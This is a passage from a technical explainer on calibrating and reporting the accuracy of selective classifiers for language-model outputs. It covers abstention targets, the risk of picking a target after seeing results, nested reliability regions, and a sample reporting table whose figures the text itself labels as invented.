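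Raising the target at every step reduces the share of jobs that finish without help from a person, because abstentions also accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps independently accepts 90 percent of its inputs, only 35 percent of jobs finish without help. A higher target would also be hard to verify, since showing an accuracy of 0.995 with 95 percent confidence takes about 600 accepted cases without an error.

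Where possible, it is better to check the final result than each step. If a classifier judges the result of all ten steps and 95 percent of the results it accepts are correct, there is no need to multiply per-step accuracies. In *Universal Verification*, Schmaltz proposes a language model with a built-in SDM estimator that judges the completed text instead of every word. The model can then make mistakes along the way, as long as the estimator can recognise a bad result.

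### Lowering the target

When the SDM search finds no region at 0.95, one option is to lower the target. Under Chow's rule, a target of 0.95 is right if an error is as bad as 20 abstentions, 0.94 if it is as bad as about 17, and 0.90 if it is as bad as 10. Few people know this ratio precisely. A developer who thinks an error is as bad as 10 to 30 abstentions could defend any target from 0.90 to about 0.97, including 0.94, where Schmaltz's Mixtral run succeeded after failing at 0.95.

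The danger is choosing the target after seeing the results. A developer who measures a classifier's accuracy and then uses that figure as the target will always meet it, but the true accuracy will be below the target about half the time. Lowering the target from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.97 until the search succeeds is a milder version of the same mistake, as is retraining with new random seeds until one produces a region.

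To avoid this, the developer should write down the target and the reason for it before running the search, and report every target and seed they tried. They should also count the errors on labelled data not used in the choice. Lin and colleagues found the bias from reusing data negligible in their experiments, but their validation sets were large.

A more systematic way to use lower targets is to build the nested regions described in the fourth section, where each search covers only the calibration cases that higher targets left out. This accepts more cases and makes the lower levels easier to interpret. Suppose 300 cases are right 99 percent of the time and another 100 are right 80 percent of the time. A single region containing all 400 would be just over 94 percent accurate and would meet a 0.94 target. With nested regions, the 300 would go into a higher level, and the lower accuracy of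 the other 100 would be visible.

Developers can also act differently at each level. Schmaltz suggests handling predictions in the high-reliability region automatically or nearly so, and using the score to decide which of the others go to more expensive tools or to people. But every level needs its own evidence. With three levels and two labels, the developer needs enough accepted cases to measure each of 12 conditional accuracies.

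### What to report

A claim that a classifier "meets a 0.95 target" is usable only if the reader can tell which cases it covers and how strong the evidence is. Here is what a full report might contain for the classifier in the fifth section that just met the standard, with class 0 as false statements and class 1 as true ones. The other details are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | One-sentence statements in English about geography, submitted by users of one website |
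| Dates | Calibration data labelled in March 2026, test data in September 2026 |
| Target and reason | 0.95, fixed before the search, because an error costs about as much as 20 checks |
| Acceptance rate | 1,000 of 3,200 test statements (31 percent) |
| Accuracy by true label | False: 895 of 900, lower limit 0.988. True: 96 of 100, lower limit 0.911 |
| Accuracy by predicted label | "False": 895 of 899, lower limit 0.990. "True": 96 of 101, lower limit 0.899 |
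| Shifts tested | Statements from social media: 60 of 2,000 accepted, all labelled "false", 57 right, lower limit 0.88 |
| Shifts not tested | Other topics, other languages, facts that changed after September 2026 |

A reader could rely on this classifier's "false" labels for geography statements from the website, but not yet on its "true" labels, or on either label for social media.

The population matters because the same model can look excellent or poor depending on how its questions are combined. He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model and measured how far its accuracy fell short of the stated target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall was 0.1 percentage points with all the questions pooled, 8.3 points with the eight benchmarks weighted equally, and 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. The pooled figure would badly mislead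 a user with mostly factual questions.

The dates matter because labels go out of date and the classifier can change. Schmaltz notes that a developer can add labelled cases to an SDM estimator's stored training data without retraining the estimator. The predicted labels stay the same, but Similarity and Distance can change, which can change whether a prediction is accepted or rejected. This could be a convenient way to keep the estimator current, but the accuracies from before the update were measured on a different accepted set, so the report should also give the date of the last addition.

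Counts are the easiest item to provide and the most useful to a reader checking the claim. The tables in *Activations* are more informative than most summaries of accuracy because they give the accuracy and the share of cases accepted for each true label and each predicted label. But they round most shares to two decimal places, so a share of 0.01 of the 4,750 social media posts could be between 24 and 71 posts. Even with no errors, 24 posts would be too few to show an accuracy of 0.95 with 95 percent confidence, while 71 would be enough.
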